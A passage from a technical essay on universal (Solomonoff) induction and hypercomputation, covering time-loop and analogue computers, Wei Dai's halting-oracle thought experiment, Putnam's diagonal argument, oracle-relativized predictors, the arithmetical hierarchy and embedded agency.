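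With a more elaborate message, the loop can solve every problem that an ordinary computer could solve with a halting oracle. Aaronson and colleagues also prove that it can't solve any others, even if the computer is quantum. A computer with a halting oracle can find the fixed points by listing approximate candidates and checking, for each one, whether repeated use of S would ever move it far away.

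They also analyse a rival model by Seth Lloyd and colleagues, in which only histories where the loop returns to its starting state can occur. This restriction is called post-selection.

| Kind of time loop | What a computer could solve with it |
|---|---|
| Deutsch's, with a size polynomial in the length of the input | Problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, all of them computable |
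| Deutsch's, with unlimited size | Everything computable with a halting oracle |
| Post-selected, where every run ends | Only computable problems |
| Post-selected, where nature also discards runs that never end | Everything computable with a halting oracle that receives all its questions at once |

The last model gets its power from discarding runs that never end. Suppose a machine answers "runs forever" with probability 1% and otherwise simulates a program P, answering "halts" if P halts. If P never halts, only the 1% of runs that answer "runs forever" remain. If P halts, all runs remain and 99% of them give the correct answer.

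Deutsch's condition is incomplete as a law of nature. If the computer adds 1 to any whole number it receives, no distribution satisfies the condition, and if it returns the number unchanged, every distribution does. Aaronson and colleagues exclude machines for which no distribution satisfies the condition.

Another problem is that the condition applies to the whole physical state of the loop, including the hardware. A computer whose circuit boards have melted, and which travels around the loop doing nothing, could satisfy it. Deutsch thought it natural to expect this kind of failure. Aaronson and colleagues consider the question open, because a computer that acted directly on the most basic components of matter might not be able to fail this way. There is also no evidence that closed timelike curves exist, and creating one seems to require exotic conditions such as negative energy density.

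### Analogue devices and Davis's criticism

An analogue device would use the digits of a physical quantity. The computer scientist Hava Siegelmann studied neural networks whose connection strengths are real numbers. If one strength is exactly h, the number whose kth digit encodes whether program k halts, the network can answer any halting question by extracting the digits one by one, much as the doubling map does. But if all the strengths are fractions, the networks compute only what Turing machines can.

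The logician Martin Davis objected that uncomputable outputs are unsurprising when the inputs are uncomputable. Whoever set the strength to h had already supplied the halting function, so the network does not compute it. A strength chosen at random would almost certainly be uncomputable too, but nobody would know how to use its digits to answer halting questions. Noise would also hide all but the first few digits.

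According to De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, Davis also argued more generally that hypercomputers violate finiteness conditions essential to Turing's analysis. The black hole and the time loop escape the complaint about inputs, because each starts with an ordinary program and a finite question, and the uncomputability comes from the spacetime. They do violate finiteness, since the black hole needs an infinite running time and the time loop must be unlimited. But this shows only that they compute in a different sense from Turing's, which their advocates accept. Timpson concludes that if Hogarth's processes are physically possible, we should extend our notion of computability to include them. Davis granted that nobody can completely rule out a physical realization of an uncomputable quantity.

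### How could anyone know that a device hypercomputes?

Suppose a sealed box answers halting questions. An ordinary program could have produced any finite list of its answers from a stored table, as with quantum bits. The program could instead store only the number of programs that halt, as with the digits of h, but working out the answers from that number could take far longer than the age of the universe. If the box answered immediately, that would rule out this second method but not the table.

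The answers are also hard to check, since running a program can never confirm that it runs forever. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that it does. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration determined which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. But a computer that searches through all possible proofs could eventually find any such proof too. So an ordinary computer could have found every answer that people can verify by running programs or by proofs from fixed axioms.

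Testing a pocket calculator directly has the same weakness. A finite number of correct sums is consistent with infinitely many functions, including uncomputable ones. People trust the calculator on untried sums because they understand how its circuits work. Etesi and Németi take this approach to hypercomputers. They define a device as realizing a function if a physical theory proves that it would give the right output for every input, and they explicitly do not require repeated tests. A well-confirmed theory could therefore justify believing that a device computes an uncomputable function, even though no series of outputs could establish this.

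But the theory would have to be reliable under the conditions on which the device depends. A calculator's circuits operate well within the range where engineers have tested the relevant physics. The black hole scheme depends on general relativity at unlimited energies and over infinite times, where no one has tested it and where quantum theory gives specific reasons to doubt it. The observer must also be confident that the computer hasn't broken down, because a broken computer sends no signal either. With even a 10^−20 chance of failure at each step, it would almost certainly fail eventually. For the lack of a signal to be good evidence, the chances of failure over infinitely many steps would have to have a small sum, so the machine would have to become more and more reliable as it ran.

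Despite these difficulties, believing in a hypercomputer could still be reasonable, and finite evidence cannot prove that every physical process is computable. Suppose a future theory made many successful and surprising predictions, implied that some device solves the halting problem, and had no equally simple computable rival. Physicists would then have a good reason to believe in the device, although they could be no more confident in its untestable answers than in the theory's account of how it works.

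## A universal predictor facing a device that answers halting questions

Although the physics of hypercomputers is doubtful, someone might one day find a device that seems to answer every halting question correctly. People could come to believe that it always does, but M's hypothesis class contains no law under which this is true. How much this worsens M's predictions depends mainly on how people choose the questions.

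### Dai's challenge

In *is induction unformalizable?*, a post to an internet mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) imagines aliens who sell sealed black boxes, each of which answers one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, so many people want to buy one. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud relies on universal induction. It gives halting oracles a probability of zero, so it attributes the sample's perfect record to chance and forbids the sale.

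The AI is right that M's hypothesis class leaves out the law under which the box is always correct. As with Nielsen's halting measurement, that law is uncomputable, even though each of its probabilities is 0 or 1.

Dai concludes that universal induction does not fully capture what people mean by induction, since enough evidence could persuade people that the box answers halting questions. He doubts that a stronger hypothesis class would help, because it would exclude still stronger devices. He had earlier proposed weighting each object by the length of its shortest description in set theory, but even this weighting gives probability zero to a device that can decide every statement of set theory.

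However, M would not treat the record as random, because its class contains many computable imitations of the box. One of them runs each program for 10^(10^100) steps and answers "runs forever" if the program has not halted by then. That number is easy to specify, and M ignores running time, so the imitation has a short program and a substantial weight. It would give the same answer as the real box whenever people could check the answer by running the program.

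### Questions from a fixed list

Suppose the scientists ask about program 1, program 2 and so on, in an order fixed in advance. A lemma that the Latvian computer scientist Janis Barzdin published in 1968 limits M's total loss on the first n answers. As with the digits of h, a short program can reconstruct the answers from the number of programs that halt, by running them all in parallel until that many have stopped. If one rounds n up to the next power of two, N = 2^k, the short program needs to store only k and m, the number of programs among the first N that halt.

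Storing m takes about k bits, and storing k takes roughly another 2·log₂ k. M's total loss is therefore at most

log₂ n + 2·log₂ log₂ n + a constant,

where the constant is mostly the length of the instructions. For a million questions, which would take 114 years at one an hour, m takes about 20 bits and k about 9. If the instructions take 500 bits, M's total loss is at most about 530 bits, compared with a million for a predictor that treats the answers as coin tosses. M can therefore give the correct answer a probability below one half at most about 530 times in a million.

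M's loss still grows without limit, by about one bit each time the list doubles. Occasionally a program halts after running far longer than any before it, and the imitations that had most of the weight get the answer wrong. M then shifts weight to imitations that wait longer. With an efficient numbering of programs, M can't do much better, because n answers reveal about log₂ n digits of Ω.

This success depends on M's unlimited computing time. Barzdin also showed that for some fixed lists, any predictor that has to answer within a computable time limit has a total loss that grows in proportion to n.

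### Questions that depend on earlier answers

An experimenter who can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers could find m directly. "Do at least 500,000 of the first 1,048,576 programs halt?" is itself a halting question, because a program can run them all and stop when the 500,000th one halts. Each such answer halves the range of possible values, so about 20 questions determine m, which then determines whether each program on the list halts.

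The experimenter can also use the device to find the binary digits of Ω. For any fraction t, a program can compute ever better lower bounds for Ω and halt if one of them exceeds t, so it halts exactly when Ω is greater than t. The experimenter first asks whether this program halts for t = 1/2. If the answer is yes, the first digit of Ω is 1, and the next question uses t = 3/4. If the answer is no, the first digit is 0, and the next question uses t = 1/4. In this way, n questions give the first n digits.

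As always with the digits of Ω, M loses about one bit per answer. Its excess loss relative to the device's true law now grows in proportion to n. On the fixed list, it grew only like log₂ n.

The difference comes from the length of the questions. To ask about the millionth digit of Ω, the experimenter must specify a threshold with a million digits. Barzdin's method can answer every question of up to L bits using only the number of halting programs of up to L bits, which takes about L bits to store. So if a simple rule chooses the questions and none is longer than 10,000 bits, M's total loss on the answers is at most a little over 10,000 bits, even if the questions depend on earlier answers. M loses a bit per answer indefinitely only if the questions keep getting longer.

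A person who believes the device works can't predict the digits of Ω either. They expect its next answer to be correct, but they can't tell from that whether it will be yes or no.

### Possible worlds or ways of reasoning?

Dai (2009) raised the problem again in an online discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that universal induction does not have to assume a computable universe. It is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to observations. If people reason computably, their reasoning about uncomputable things is one of the programs in M's mixture. By the regret guarantee, if a person's method of prediction fits in a million-bit program, M's total loss exceeds that person's by at most a million bits on any sequence, including the answers of a halting device.

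On this view, M's hypotheses are ways of reasoning and need not describe possible worlds. Some of them treat the device's past answers about which programs halt as reliable, and use those answers to predict something else.

Suppose the experimenter asks two devices for the digits of Ω, and the second always answers just after the first. M loses about one bit on each of the first device's answers, but a very short program can predict the second device's answers by copying the first's. If this program is 50 bits longer than the one that treats both devices' answers as coin flips, its weight catches up after 50 matching pairs. M's total loss on a million pairs is then about a million bits, instead of two million.

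The second device could also answer ordinary halting questions. Once the first device has revealed k digits of Ω, a short program can use them to compute whether any given program of up to k bits halts. M would then predict the second device's answers to all such questions, as someone who believed in both devices would.

The example needs two devices because M gains little from a single device if everything else in the world is computable. M can already learn to predict the result of any computable search, because its definition allows unlimited computation. The device would still be very valuable to a mathematician with limited time, who could use it to learn that a search for a counterexample will never succeed.

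Yudkowsky's reply answers the charge that M would predict worse than a person who believed in the box, at least as measured by log loss. But Dai's story required a judgment on whether the box is genuine, and the reply doesn't provide one. M assigns probabilities to observations, and its mixture contains no statement that the box will answer every future question correctly.

Sterkenburg calls a predictor universally reliable if it succeeds in every computable world, and universally optimal if it does about as well as any computable method, whatever the world. He compares the second standard to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work but argued that it will work if any method does.

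### Bets that depend on tiny probabilities

Dai objected that someone who reasons computably could make better bets than M. In one of his examples, an adversary makes every one of M's guesses wrong, which is a weakness if predictors are scored by their number of mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that M's probabilities would then approach one half, so M would lose only finitely many more bits than a predictor that treated the sequence as fair coin flips.

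Dai then proposed a game without an adversary. It uses the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine started on a blank tape can take before it halts. These numbers eventually outgrow every computable function. The data consist of BB(1) ones, a zero, BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. In each round the player bets on the next bit. A bet on 0 pays 1 if correct and nothing otherwise, while a bet on 1 always pays 2^−100.

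A person who knows how the sequence works always bets on 1. After the first few runs, the next zero is so far away that the tiny payments in the meantime add up to far more than the single payment for predicting it. But a player who uses M's probabilities bets on 0 whenever M gives it a probability above 2^−100. Dai argues that this happens in rounds that are easy to describe, such as when the current run becomes exactly twice as long as the previous one. Once the runs are long enough, these bets always fail. Because they recur in every run, the player's total shortfall grows without limit.

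This does not contradict the regret guarantee. Giving a probability of 2^−100 to something that doesn't happen adds only about 10^−30 bits to M's log loss, but here it can change the bet. A person can sometimes prove that one bet is better than another without being able to compute the expected payoff of either. The reply that M matches every computable reasoner therefore holds for log loss but not for every kind of decision. But each bad bet in Dai's game loses only 2^−100, so the example shows a weakness in principle rather than a likely source of large losses.

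### A standard that no computable method can meet

M is not a method that people could use, which is awkward if its purpose is to match every such method. Sterkenburg traces the difficulty to an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by repeatedly calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, so a rival program predicts it perfectly, but the original predictor loses at least one bit at every step. Therefore, no computable predictor can match all the others.

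Counting every limit-computable predictor, including M, as a method doesn't solve the problem. Putnam's construction, carried out with a halting oracle, produces a limit-computable sequence on which M fails. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. He also sees no reason to prefer M to a simpler mixture of only the computable measures if the predictor no longer has to be computable. Abram Demski, a participant in the 2009 discussion, made the related point that other uncomputable mixtures dominate M, so M is not the only predictor that matches every computable reasoner.

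The usual response is to treat M as an ideal and use a computable approximation, for example one that runs each program for a limited time. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that this undermines another standard defence of M, which answers the objection that M depends on the choice of universal machine. The defence is that all versions of M converge to the same predictions, with probability 1 according to each version. Computable approximations need not converge, because by Putnam's argument each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the sequences can differ between approximations.

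The same evidence can drive two predictors towards complete disagreement. For example, one very crude predictor might treat every sequence as fair coin tosses, while another gives half its weight to the coin and half to the law that every bit is 0. If both see only zeros, the second becomes almost certain that the zeros will continue forever, while the first always gives this a probability of zero. Neth cites a theorem that whenever one predictor gives a positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to such a disagreement. Defenders could restrict themselves to approximations that agree on what is impossible, but all of these would then rule out some of the same computable sequences.

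Even a very close approximation can fail badly in a particular world. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits, when the data come from the mixture itself. They have in mind language models, which learn by minimizing log loss on varied data. For a law μ, the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most of order K(μ), but for infinitely many laws the approximation's can be of order

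K(μ) + η·2^K(μ).

The reason is that errors after a rare history hardly affect the average. Suppose the mixture gives some history a probability of 2^−40, and the approximation replaces its next N predictions along one continuation with coin tosses. This adds at most N·2^−40 bits to the expected loss, which stays within η = 0.001 for N up to about 1.1 billion. In a deterministic world that produces this history and continuation, the approximation makes all 1.1 billion useless predictions.

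Li and Teng also prove that the extra squared error, averaged over all laws by prior weight, is only of order η. An approximation can therefore do well in most worlds and still fail in a few with low prior weight, and a world with an apparent halting device could easily be one of those few. If the shortest program for a good imitation of the device has several hundred bits, the factor 2^K(μ) is so large that, even with a tiny η, the bound guarantees almost nothing about the approximation's predictions in that world.

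### Reasoners who use the device themselves

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the people compared with M reason computably, but people who owned a halting device could use it in their reasoning. Dai suggested treating such a person and the device as one reasoner with an uncomputable prior, and this reasoner might beat M.

Whether a person with such a device could outpredict M depends on what M observes. If M receives the device's answers when the person does, the person is only applying a computable method to shared data, and the regret guarantee covers that method. But if the person privately asks one device for the digits of Ω and then bets on the answers of a second, the person loses nothing, while M, which sees only the second device, loses about one bit per answer. If the person announced each prediction in advance, M could learn to copy it. The same would apply if the human brain relied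 on some uncomputable process.

A halting device would also let its owner calculate M's predictions. "Is M(x) greater than t?" is a halting question, since a program can add up the contributions to M(x) and stop when the total exceeds t. After a million observations, the logarithm of M(x) lies in a range of about a million bits, and finding it to within a millionth of a bit takes about 40 questions. Comparing the two possible next bits takes about 80 questions, or a little over three days at one question an hour. If the next bit were the answer to a known halting question, the owner could get it from the device with one question, in an hour.

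## Universal induction with an oracle

In a world with a halting device, a person who owns one can make predictions that M can't match. One remedy is to give the predictor an oracle too. If the programs in its mixture can query the oracle, its hypothesis class grows to include laws that no algorithm can compute, and the theorems about M still hold. But every oracle leaves some laws outside the class, so we need a reason to choose a particular oracle.

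### The same theorems for a larger class

Ebtekar and colleagues give the universal machine a second input tape that holds a fixed infinite string q, the oracle. A program can look up any bit of q. The relativized predictor M^q is defined as M is, so M^q(x) is the probability that the output begins with x when fair coin flips supply the program. If q is all zeros, M^q is ordinary M. In a halting oracle H, the kth bit is 1 if the kth program halts and 0 if it doesn't, so H consists of the binary digits of h, the number from the wave example.

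M^q is again a weighted mixture of machines. An algorithm can still list these machines, because it needs only their instruction tables and not the contents of the oracle. Dominance therefore holds as before, and up to a constant factor

M^q(x) ≥ 2^−K^q(μ) · μ(x),

where K^q(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ with the help of q. The regret guarantee and the convergence guarantee both follow from dominance by the same steps as for M, with K^q(μ) in place of K(μ). Neither proof depends on how a machine gets its results. For a world that never stops supplying observations, the class now contains exactly the measures that are computable with access to q. Since a machine may ignore its oracle, adding one raises the predictor's total loss by at most a constant.

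M loses about one bit per digit on the digits of Ω. A program with access to H can find each digit by looking up whether a suitable program halts, as the experimenter did with the halting device. If this program is 500 bits long, M^H loses at most about 500 bits in total on all the digits.

The oracle also helps when Ω affects only the probabilities of the observations. In the earlier series of coins, where each toss was slightly biased towards one digit of Ω, M's excess loss grew by about 0.08 bits per toss forever. The distribution of the tosses is computable with access to H, so the total excess loss of M^H is at most the length in bits of a program that computes the distribution using H. The same bound applies to a single coin whose bias is Ω, while M's excess loss on that coin grows like ½·log₂ n over n tosses.

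But M^H has limits of the same kind. Let Ω^H be the probability that a random program halts when it may consult H. The proof that M loses about n bits on the first n digits of Ω also works for M^H and Ω^H, so M^H loses about n bits on the first n digits of Ω^H. M^H would have the same trouble with a device that answered halting questions about programs with a halting oracle as M had with Dai's black box.

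### How uncomputable is M?

"Program k halts" means that there is a step at which program k halts, and an algorithm can check any given step. "Program k prints infinitely many bits" has a more complicated form: for every n, there is a step by which the program has printed n bits. The arithmetical hierarchy classifies sets of numbers by how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" their definitions need:

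- Σ₁ sets have definitions of the form "there is …", and Π₁ sets have definitions of the form "for every …".
- Σ₂ sets have the form "there is … such that for every …", and Π₂ sets have the form "for every … there is …". Higher levels continue the pattern.
- A set is Δₙ if it is both Σₙ and Πₙ.

Algorithms can decide membership in exactly the Δ₁ sets. The Δ₂ sets are those for which some algorithm's guesses about membership eventually settle on the right answer. The logician Emil Post proved that a machine with a halting oracle can decide exactly the Δ₂ sets, a machine with an oracle for the Σ₂ sets can decide exactly the Δ₃ sets, and so on, with a stronger oracle at each level.

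A real-valued quantity gets its place in the hierarchy from the question "Is it greater than t?", asked for every fraction t. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, used this method to place four versions of M:

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁ | Δ₂ |
| M, rescaled at every step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
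| M without the programs that stop producing output | Π₂ | Δ₃ |
| The version without those programs, multiplied by a constant so that its probabilities sum to one | Δ₃ | Δ₃ |

None of these entries can be lowered, although for the bottom two rows Leike and Hutter prove this only for specially designed universal machines.

Their proof that M's predictions are not lower-semicomputable uses the partly patterned streams on which raw M can fail. If the predictions were lower-semicomputable, one could build a lower-semicomputable semimeasure that copies M's predictions on the odd-numbered bits and gives probability 1 to each even-numbered bit repeating the one before. M would dominate this semimeasure, so its total loss on the even-numbered bits would be finite. But there is a stream of repeated bits on which the probability M gives to the repetitions does not converge to 1, so its total loss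 on the even-numbered bits is infinite.

More surprisingly, leaving out programs that stop, as in the third row, raises M by a whole level, since one must know which programs print forever. To prove this, Leike and Hutter design a universal machine on which a special program for each n prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then continues only as long as certain checks succeed. For example, it might print another zero each time program n prints a bit. Every other program is paired with one of equal length that prints the same output with 0s and 1s exchanged. With programs that stop left out, the predictor therefore gives equal probabilities to "n + 1 ones, then a zero" and "n + 1 zeros, then a one", unless the special program prints forever, in which case they differ by 2^−(n+2). An algorithm that approximated both probabilities in the limit would eventually settle whether program n prints forever,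 for every n, and no algorithm can do that.

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal model of learning should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise an ordinary computer could not approach its answers even with unlimited time. M meets this condition, but M^H does not, because it is one level higher, with string probabilities at Σ₂ and predictions at Δ₃.

### Which classes contain a universal element?

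Any countable set of laws has a mixture that dominates every law in the set. The difficulty is that the mixture may be harder to compute than the laws in it. In 2003, Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures and asked, for each of the 49 ordered pairs, whether some member of one class dominates every member of the other. Four basic results settle all the cases. The main ones are:

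| Does such a law dominate… | all computable measures? | all lower-semicomputable semimeasures? | all limit-computable measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable semimeasure | no | no | no |
| Lower-semicomputable semimeasure | yes | yes | no |
| Limit-computable measure | yes | yes | no |

M accounts for the "yes" entries in the middle row, and its rescaled version accounts for those in the bottom row. The class of lower-semicomputable semimeasures is special because it contains its own universal element. The last column shows that no limit-computable law dominates every limit-computable measure. M^H dominates them all, so it cannot be limit-computable.

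The diagonal argument against M, Putnam's construction with a halting oracle, also proves the last column. For any limit-computable semimeasure ρ, a machine with the oracle can estimate ρ's probabilities for 0 and 1 to within 0.1 at each step and choose the bit with the lower estimate. ρ then gives the chosen bit probability at most 0.6, so it loses at least 0.73 bits per step. (If ρ ever gives a string probability zero, it fails to dominate.) The chosen sequence is limit-computable, and so is the law that gives it probability 1. That law has zero loss on the sequence, so ρ does not dominate it.

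The argument also shows that there is no largest class that a limit-computable predictor can dominate, a fact Hutter mentions. Given any limit-computable predictor, one can build the sequence that defeats it, then average the predictor with the law of that sequence. The average is still limit-computable, and it dominates the law of that sequence as well as everything the original predictor dominated.

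In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg explains how semimeasures seem to escape this kind of argument. Suppose an algorithm could list all computable functions f₁, f₂, … that give an answer for every input. The function whose value at i is fᵢ(i) + 1 would then be computable but missing from the list. The contradiction disappears if the functions may fail to give an answer for some inputs, because fᵢ(i) may then be undefined. Allowing semimeasures to lose probability avoids the contradiction in a similar way, which is why their class can contain a universal element.

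However, a predictor has to give probabilities for the next bit. M's next-bit probabilities are only limit-computable, and the class of limit-computable predictors has no universal element. Restricting the class to predictors whose next-bit probabilities are lower-semicomputable doesn't help, because each of them fails on some computable sequence. To build such a sequence, we add zeros until the rising estimates show that the predictor gives the next zero a probability above one half, put a one there instead, and repeat. If the search ever fails, the predictor keeps giving the next zero a probability of at most one half, so it fails on the computable sequence that continues with zeros forever.

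Sterkenburg adds that the problem recurs at every level of the hierarchy. The predictions of M^H are Δ₃, and with a Σ₂ oracle one can build a Δ₃ sequence on which M^H always fails. Mixing the universal predictors of all the levels, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, doesn't help either. The mixture dominates every law in the hierarchy, but it can't belong to any level, because the diagonal argument would then produce a law at that level that it fails to dominate. Reflective oracles, which may answer some questions at random, avoid this regress.

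### Machines that may revise their output

The monotone machines used to define M cannot change a bit once they have printed it. Schmidhuber's general Turing machines can change any earlier output, and a program describes a sequence if it changes each bit only finitely many times. By a standard theorem, the sequences that can be described this way are exactly those that an ordinary machine can print with the help of a halting oracle.

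His enumerable output machines lie between these machines and the monotone ones. They may revise their output only if the new version comes later in dictionary order, so they may change 0110 to 0111 or 1000, but not to 0101.

Each type of machine defines its own complexity: the length of the shortest program whose output converges to a given object. No finite program on a monotone machine prints all the digits of Ω, but a short program on an enumerable output machine does, by writing successively better lower bounds for Ω, which only move the output later in dictionary order. Schmidhuber proved that there are also objects "more random" than Ω, with short descriptions on general machines but none on enumerable output machines. The complexity defined by enumerable output machines is limit-computable, but the one for general machines is not, because even an algorithm that may revise its answers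 can't determine, for every program, whether the program's output converges.

Random programs for enumerable output machines also give a new universal predictor, for the class of measures that Schmidhuber calls cumulatively enumerable. A measure belongs to this class if an algorithm, given any string, can approximate from below the total probability of all strings of the same length that come later in dictionary order. For the string 101, this total is the probability of 110 plus that of 111. The probability of a single string is the difference between two such totals, so it is limit-computable but need not be lower-semicomputable.

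The class contains a measure that dominates all the others and also dominates M. Up to a constant factor, this measure assigns x the probability that an enumerable output machine with random input produces an output beginning with x. The existence of such a measure is consistent with Hutter's table because the class is smaller than the class of all limit-computable measures.

This predictor loses only a constant number of bits on all the digits of Ω, without an oracle. Its loss is also constant on a fixed list of halting questions, if 1 stands for "halts" and 0 for "runs forever". A short program starts with zeros and changes the kth bit to 1 when it finds that program k halts, and each change moves the output later in dictionary order. M's loss on the same list grows like log₂ n.

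The result depends on the choice of labels. If 0 stood for "halts" instead, the program's changes would move the output earlier in dictionary order, and the law of the answers would not belong to the class. Averaging the predictor with its mirror image, which exchanges 0s and 1s, fixes this. The average is still limit-computable and handles both labellings, but it is only one more step in a series that has no last member. So even if we require the ideal predictor to be limit-computable, that requirement doesn't single out M.

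### The oracle as background information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a different reason for choosing an oracle. They take q to be the information a predictor has before the data arrive. Their example is an AI program that works through a computer's command line and can read the computer's disks and the internet. A program that writes out *Hamlet* in full would be long, but a short download command produces the same text. A short program with access to q therefore represents a method that is accessible to this predictor, whether or not the method is simple in any absolute sense.

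Background data is a finite string, so it changes less than a halting oracle does. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can build any finite string into the universal machine, and M^q is then ordinary M for a different machine. It may start with much better predictions, but its hypothesis class is the same. Adding uncomputable laws to the class requires an infinite, uncomputable oracle, so even a copy of the entire internet would not add one.

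It also matters whether past data go on the oracle tape or into the stream that M predicts. Suppose the past is a long run of zeros. If M has predicted them one by one, it gives a very low probability to the next symbol being 1. If the zeros are on the oracle tape and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run. This is because the fresh predictor must do nearly as well on the new data alone as every predictor with a short program, including one that always predicts 1. Starting afresh for each batch of data gives a separate guarantee for each batch, but multiplies the bound on the total regret by the number of batches.

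Their main theorem extends the bound on M's regret against a predictor that knew the whole initial state of the doubling map. It allows q to be any infinite string, so it also covers halting oracles. Let p be the rival's complete code. The information that p holds about the data x is again the drop in the predictor's loss if it could also read p:

I(p : x | q) = log₂ M^(p,q)(x) − log₂ M^q(x).

Then, on any data x,

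loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant.

The proof uses the fact that a universal predictor with p as its oracle can run the rival. M^p therefore dominates the rival with a constant that doesn't depend on p, and the regret is at most log₂ M^p(x) − log₂ M^q(x), plus that constant. Giving M^p access to q as well can lower its loss but can't raise it by more than a constant, so the difference is at most the information term plus a constant.

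With an empty oracle, a rival whose code contains Ω has about n bits of information about the first n digits of Ω, so the theorem allows M to do n bits worse. With q = H, the same code adds only a constant amount of information, and the regret of M^H is bounded. The bound is also finite for some rivals with infinitely complex code. For example, if a rival's code contains an endless random seed unrelated to the data, the rival's K^q is infinite, but the seed contains almost no information about x.

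Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short procedure can reliably create such information. If a program of r bits, with access to q and to random coin tosses, writes the rival's code, the expected information in that code about any fixed data is at most r bits plus a constant. The chance that the actual information exceeds this bound by 20 bits is less than one in a million. An engineer who follows a 1,000-bit procedure can therefore expect to beat M^q by at most about 1,000 bits in total, unless they have information missing from q.

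These results hold only for log loss. For other ways of scoring predictions, Ebtekar and colleagues speculate that a similar bound might need to count information from the halting problem for machines that can consult q.

### Is every stopping point arbitrary?

Sterkenburg objects that if the hypothesis class is a claim about what the world might be like, restricting it to any particular level of the hierarchy looks arbitrary, and so does assuming computability. This seems right, since it would be strange to assume a halting oracle merely because the world might contain a halting device, when it might equally contain a device one level higher.

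Ebtekar and colleagues concede much of this. They consider the convergence guarantee philosophically weak because a predictor's background information does not limit how complex its environment is. That information does limit which rival methods the predictor could have used, so they base their argument on regret instead. A predictor need not match a rival whose code contains next year's data, because it could not have used that rival. The same applies to a rival whose code contains Ω if nobody has a way to obtain Ω. On this view, H belongs in q only if the predictor has a halting device.

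The limit-computable predictors that outperform M are a harder case, because they have short programs and anyone can start running them. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that such a predictor has to use its estimates at some point. One with a short program can gain k bits on M^q only if it runs for roughly as long as the longest-running k-bit program that halts. The longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. A known six-state machine, which can be specified in fewer than 60 bits, takes more steps to halt than the value of a tower of exponents with one 2 for every atom in the observable universe. So, apart from constants, no physical computer could gain a 60-bit advantage.

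This reply convincingly defends M^q against rivals that people could build. It still assumes something about physics, because Ebtekar and colleagues use the physical Church–Turing thesis to argue that whoever designs the rival is following an algorithm. But their argument requires the thesis to hold only for designers and their tools, while the convergence guarantee requires it to hold for everything that affects the observations. In a world full of uncomputable processes that nobody could harness, M^q would still do nearly as well as any method its inhabitants could devise, but its predictions might be far from the true probabilities.

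## A world that contains the predictor

An oracle enlarges the predictor's hypothesis class, but the theory still places the predictor outside the world, where it receives observations and affects nothing. Any predictor that people build will be part of the world it observes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that such a predictor cannot hold a complete model of its world, whatever the laws of physics, because the model would have to cover both the predictor and everything around it. Realizability could then fail even in a computable universe.

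They contrast this situation with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses a version of M to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Every environment in its hypothesis class is computable, but AIXI is not, so none of those environments contains AIXI.

### Uncomputable, too large or responsive

A world might contain M, or an equally powerful machine. Since M's predictions are uncomputable, a world in which a machine acts on them can have an uncomputable law. In the worst case, the machine carries out Putnam's construction against M. M's probabilities then approach one half, as they do with Dai's adversary, so M eventually predicts the machine's output as it would predict the flips of a fair coin.

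A computable world can still be too large for a predictor inside it. A cellular automaton might have a million black or white cells, 1,000 of which make up the predictor. The predictor has 2^1,000 possible states and the world has 2^1,000,000, so most states of the world have no description that would fit in the predictor's memory. If the world started from a simple pattern, the predictor might still store a short program that generates the world. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent could know the true physics and initial conditions in this way but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. An exact prediction could require simulating all million cells, including the predictor's own, before the world reached the predicted moment.

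M can predict this automaton because it has unlimited memory and time. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains rationality only for an agent much bigger than its environment, while an embedded agent also faces problems of a different kind, such as reasoning about itself. The usual defense of M as an ideal doesn't answer them, because their objection isn't that nobody can run M.

A problem arises when the world reacts to predictions. In one example, a construction crew sees a map of a road's planned route and deliberately builds the road elsewhere, so no map the crew sees can be accurate. A probabilistic forecast can still be accurate if the reaction varies gradually with the forecast. Suppose a city announces a probability p of a traffic jam, and some drivers then stay at home, which makes the true probability 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0.6 is accurate, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.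 But if an opponent causes a jam whenever the forecast is below one half and prevents one otherwise, every forecast is wrong, however much computing power went into it.

The opponent's rule is nevertheless easy to learn. If M receives each announced forecast before the outcome, the rescaled version of M will learn to predict the outcome from the announcement. But announcing that prediction in advance would make it false.

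### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A small example shows what can happen when the truth is missing from the hypothesis class. A predictor observes a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3, and starts with equal confidence in both. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, and tails is twice as likely under the first. Each flip therefore doubles or halves the odds:

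log₂(odds of 2/3 against 1/3) = number of heads − number of tails.

For a fair coin, this difference is a random walk with steps of one bit. After 10,000 flips it is typically about √10,000 = 100 bits from zero, which means odds of 2^100 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. The chance that the odds are still within about 1,000 to 1 is only 9%. The predictor now gives one side of the coin a probability of almost exactly 2/3, so its expected loss on the next flip is

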